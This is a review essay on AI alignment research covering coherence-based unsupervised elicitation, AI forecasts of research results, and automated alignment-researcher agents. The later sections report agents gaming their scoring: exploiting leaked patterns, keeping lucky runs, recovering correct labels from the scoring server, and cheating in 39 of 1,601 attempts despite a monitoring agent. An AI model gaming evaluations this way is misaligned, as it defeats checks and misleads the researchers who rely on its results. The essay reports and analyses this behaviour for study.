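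The results from the simpler methods don't quite settle this. Bootstrapping never calculates mutual predictability but tends to increase it, because the model chooses each new label based on earlier ones. The January results do suggest that ICM's computationally intensive search is unnecessary on these benchmarks.

There is better evidence that coherence itself is useful. Wen and colleagues had already found that ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) made a similar comparison using people's opinions. (Shi Feng also co-authored the ICM paper.) They used ICM to label examples of how a group, such as the people of one country or the supporters of one party, would answer survey questions. A model prompted with these examples predicted the group's other answers about as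 well as one prompted with real survey results, scoring 71.7% against 71.2% on national opinions and 81.9% against 81.0% on American political opinions. Scrambling the labels without changing their overall accuracy lowered performance by about eight points on both sets of opinions.

One possible reason is that ICM's mistakes fit the pattern of its other labels, while random mistakes disrupt it. This consistency makes the labels easier to generalize from, but would also make a systematic mistake easier to learn.

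But Mahbub and colleagues also found that ICM's examples didn't significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and made them worse for Brazil. One small model did worse with the examples than without them on three of four datasets. These failures seem to be a more realistic form of the sun-poem problem, since a model can't supply opinions it has barely learned about. For such groups, asking people the questions ICM was least certain about worked better than asking the same number of arbitrary questions.

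### Three harder tests

Coherent labels need not be true. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that methods like ICM work because searching for coherent answers amounts to preferring answers with a short description. A consistent human misconception might also have a short description. The mentor on the forum similarly wrote that the value of ICM would depend on cases where what an AI system knows people want to hear differs from what it believes to be true.

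In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test such cases. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because of ICM's cost. They also tested CCS and related methods that read a model's internal activity, as well as *easy-to-hard* training, in which a model learns from labeled easy examples and then attempts harder ones. None of the methods they tested performed well reliably.

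They first tested the methods on data with a feature more salient than truth. In one experiment, they added a note to each math problem saying that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation, presumably a less salient feature, usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. In another experiment, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and almost every method produced labels that matched the speaker's politics more closely than the facts. Bootstrapping, however, resisted a similar distraction in a test on offensive comments.

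The second challenge was a lopsided training set. A developer looking for malicious computer commands will have mostly, and possibly only, safe examples. Canavan and colleagues measured how well each method ranked safe commands above malicious ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that relied on those examples scored above 0.75. Easy-to-hard training, which did not use the set, reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Imbalance did not always hurt performance, since some methods did as well or better on math when every training example was wrong.

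For the third challenge, the researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the math and uncertain about the politics, but every method was nearly as confident, or more confident, about the politics. A March 2026 summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, adds that bootstrapping ended up marking all the liberal answers correct. The researchers acknowledge that mixing school math with political claims is unrealistic.

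A commenter on the forum had already argued that papers on elicitation should report whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, because a model trained against an overconfident reward model might exploit the reward model's mistakes. The mentor replied that inflating all of a reward model's scores equally does not change which answer scores higher, and was more worried about reward models that score very bad answers above very good ones. That reply makes sense for ranking two answers, but it is less reassuring when a question has no right answer and the developer needs to know that.

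As remedies, Canavan and colleagues tried combining several label-free predictors and mixing label-free methods with easy-to-hard training. Both helped in some tests, but not dependably. Developers most need these methods where they have no correct labels to check the results against. If a company used one to look for AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice, it might not find out the method had failed until the damage was done.

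## Using AI to predict and carry out research

Research ideas are hard to judge in advance, but an experiment can often show later whether they worked. Three of Wen's studies from 2025 and 2026 depend on being able to check ideas this way. The first tests whether a language model can predict the results of experiments, and the other two have AI agents run experiments.

### Predicting which idea will work

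In the prediction study, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Wen and colleagues gave a model descriptions of two research ideas and a set of benchmarks, and asked it to predict which idea would do better on more of the benchmarks. The ideas might be two ways of "jailbreaking" a chatbot, meaning getting past its safety training. The researchers took ideas and results from conference papers and paired only ideas that the same paper had compared, because separate papers often use different setups. After student checkers corrected or removed faulty examples, 1,585 test pairs remained. Each included at least one idea published after the main model's training data ended in June 2024.

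That model was GPT-4.1, which the researchers trained on 6,000 older pairs and combined with an agent that searched for related papers and summarized them. It reached 77% accuracy, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 with the search agent but no extra training. The researchers asked every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score about 25%, although the researchers describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing. Some of the gain from training may have come from more consistent answers rather than better judgment.

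For comparison, they recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. The test covered only 45 pairs. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of them (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic raised the human score to 27 (60.0%). The system's "large margin" is over the majority vote. It beat the best experts by only two pairs, although their score is inflated because they were chosen after the results were in.

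A paper usually reports that its own method beats older ones, so a model might do well by always picking the newer idea. The researchers found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also made little difference. They also tested 289 other possible shortcuts suggested by a language model. On average, the system scored 81.3% when the shortcut favored the right answer and 68.5% when it favored the wrong one. The gap suggests a moderate bias, for instance toward complicated or specialized ideas, but the system was clearly doing more than following any one of these shortcuts.

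The researchers also tested the system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, about half of them based on AI-generated ideas. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is only suggestive. Wen and colleagues propose using such a system to rank ideas before anyone spends money testing them, or as a reward for training models to generate better ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models trained for a similar task can match or beat leading general models, but it does not measure how much their rankings would help in practice.

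### Agents working on weak-to-strong supervision

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* goes further by having AI agents come up with the ideas and test them. The agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from those imperfect labels. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

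Wen and colleagues measure success by *performance gap recovered* (PGR). With *A* for accuracy on test data, this is

PGR = (*A*ₘₑₜₕₒ𝒹 − *A*weak) / (*A*gold − *A*weak)

Here *A*weak is the weak teacher's accuracy, *A*gold is the strong student's accuracy when trained on gold labels, and *A*ₘₑₜₕₒ𝒹 is the student's accuracy with the method under test. If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 80% with gold labels but 75% with only the teacher's labels, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR near 1 means that the student does almost as well as it would with gold labels, though it may still be wrong fairly often.

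The researchers used nine automated alignment researchers (AARs), all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a pretrained Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to choose the better of two chat responses. Each agent proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and analyzed the results in its own isolated computing environment. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code. The correct labels stayed on a separate server, which returned a PGR for any predictions an agent submitted.

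After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents had reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the authors had spent seven days tuning four published methods, including a form of unsupervised elicitation, and their best result was 0.23. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the agents could invent methods and spent far more hours on the problem, while the authors were tuning existing ones.

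One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how much to trust each of the teacher's labels. It first prompts the untrained student to pick the better response, using several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly and consistently the student favors one response. It then estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of examples, such as those where the teacher's confidence is low or the student's answer differs. It combines the two using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

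For example, suppose the student's answers imply a 70% chance that response A is better, but the teacher chooses B. The chance that A is better then falls to 61% if the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, and to 21% if the teacher is right 90% of the time. The student trains on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels. The method then uses the trained student's predictions to improve its estimate of the teacher's errors and repeats the training. Like ICM, it relies on knowledge already in the stronger model.

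The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing the weights of training examples or studying the student's internal activity. A second team of nine agents had no assigned directions and soon concentrated on a few ideas, especially training the student on its own predictions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, that second team reached a PGR almost three times the researchers' 0.23. Assigning directions seems to have helped by keeping agents from duplicating each other's work, though there was only one team of each kind.

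In smaller development runs, agents did worse with more detailed guidance. A fixed sequence of steps led them to start full training runs before they had checked the assumption behind an idea, while agents without a prescribed workflow tended to run a small test first. Agents also did badly when given lists of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, partly because many of the ideas sounded sensible but did not work. The prediction study was meant to address this problem, but the agents did not use its system.

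### Gaming the score and transferring the methods

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they used the scores to decide what to try next. A test set should measure how a finished method performs on data not used to develop it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set effectively became a validation set, which is used to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 probably reflects choices that happened to suit those examples.

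Agents also gamed the score. They found patterns in the data that gave answers away, kept lucky training runs and used the scoring system to recover correct labels. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones when the researchers tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

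The better evidence comes from data the agents had not used in their search. The researchers applied two of the methods to math and coding, adjusting their settings but not their design. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The other scored 0.75 on math but made coding performance worse. This second method depended on the student's judgments before training, which were much weaker for code.

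The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-weighting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the 0.97 method would work on a larger model. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out Sonnet 4's knowledge well enough, since they asked it only for a one-word choice and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. That is plausible, but the study still did not show a benefit for a production model.

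### Ten alignment failures

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues addresses the more practical problem of training models to stop specific undesirable behaviors. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in teams of five on small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and used the scores to plan the next attempt.

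The measure resembles PGR, but its upper limit is a perfect benchmark score. For each failure, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. This makes it harder to score well by improving one benchmark and neglecting the others.

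| Alignment failure | Behavior | Gap closed by best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Saying something it privately "knows" is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting demographics affect its output | 60% |
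| Privacy violation | Misusing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert action for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten, which is much better evidence than the scores the agents were trying to raise. But some hidden benchmarks were fairly similar to the visible ones. For power seeking, the agents worked on one set of text-adventure games and the researchers tested the result on other games from the same benchmark. The methods also did better on almost all the tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad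 behavior from another. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues tried to prevent the gaming seen in April. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test examples. A monitoring agent had to approve their code, and each agent had to write up its method before seeing the results. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result. The reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the true number could be higher if the model tends to miss its own kind of misconduct.

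To compare the agents with people, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. But the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The report on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog says that, for these reasons, this is not a direct comparison.

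The agents' advantage also depends on which human proposals they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, according to Anthropic's shorter announcement. A fairer test would have let the researchers see their scores and try again.

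Starting the agents from human ideas did not help either. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's proposal did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents different human ideas made no difference, although varied starting points had helped in April. One possible reason is that the August agents had already read a survey of existing methods, which contained many human ideas.

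Anthropic first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized Alignment Failures". The researchers don't explain the change in the revised abstract, but the new title better fits a study that relied on established benchmarks. The abstract in Anthropic's original PDF also said the methods worked while "preserving general capability", which they later changed to "largely preserving". The new wording is more accurate, because scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the researchers' check because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

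In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution, which used around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The agent's result was better than the April trial's on a production-scale model. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But the agent was optimizing for the same kind of audit that measured its success, and Anthropic's full training has to cover many problems outside these ten.

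### Evaluation and the limits of automation

In the April study, Wen and colleagues argue that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. If agents can easily try hundreds of ideas, the harder job is to find a measure that they can improve without exploiting its flaws. Both studies support this, since much of the researchers' effort went into preventing or detecting cheating. The claim is less convincing for problems where nobody has worked out what to measure.

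Wen and colleagues suggest that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision could help with some of those problems. It could help train agents to judge work that has no simple score, such as how well another agent plans a research project. Agents would first solve a measurable problem, and people would then apply the solution to less measurable ones.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. On tasks that are hard to supervise, some errors will go unnoticed. A forum version of the paper adds that these errors will be correlated, because the agents share training data and model weights and their studies share assumptions. If ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a danger and their errors are independent,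 the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If the studies all depend on the same faulty assumption, that chance could be close to 10%.

Chen and colleagues answer this type of concern by noting that their agents worked on problems where a method's success is measured by a benchmark rather than judged by a person. This is a good defense of their experiment, but it also means that the results may not apply to research that is harder to supervise. Benchmarks can also share a blind spot, in which case a large number of successful experiments is less reassuring than it seems.

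Researchers also disagree about how easily people can check what the agents did. Wen and colleagues write that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes more difficulty in three projects at the research organization Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often came away with the wrong impression. The two accounts may be compatible, since understanding one successful method is easier than reconstructing everything that led to it. Wen and colleagues expect agents' ideas to become harder to verify if training rewards only results, and they suggest also training agents to make their work understandable.

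Wen defended a broader role for automation in the comments on Ryan Greenblatt's post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). Greenblatt argues that companies might make AI very good at improving easily checked measures without making it much better at safety research that is hard to check. One commenter proposed building more environments for training automated alignment researchers. Another doubted that this would solve scalable oversight, arguing that once models consistently did better research than people, people would no longer be able to tell how good the work was or whether the models were using their full abilities.

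This was the comment Wen said conflated elicitation with scalable oversight. The commenter replied that the question was instead how training environments for other tasks would help with oversight. Wen then asked whether the commenter thought methods discovered on some tasks would fail to generalize to others. The evidence so far is mixed. One of the April study's two methods failed on coding, and Canavan and colleagues found no elicitation method that worked reliably on their harder tests.

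Wen's other suggestion was to train agents on tasks that are beyond human ability but still have objective answers, such as predicting research results or the subtext of what people say. In the study on predicting research results, the experts' majority vote was about as accurate as a coin toss, but completed experiments supplied the correct answers. Training on such tasks would avoid relying on human judgment where it is weakest, but would leave the commenter's question open for research whose results no experiment can check.
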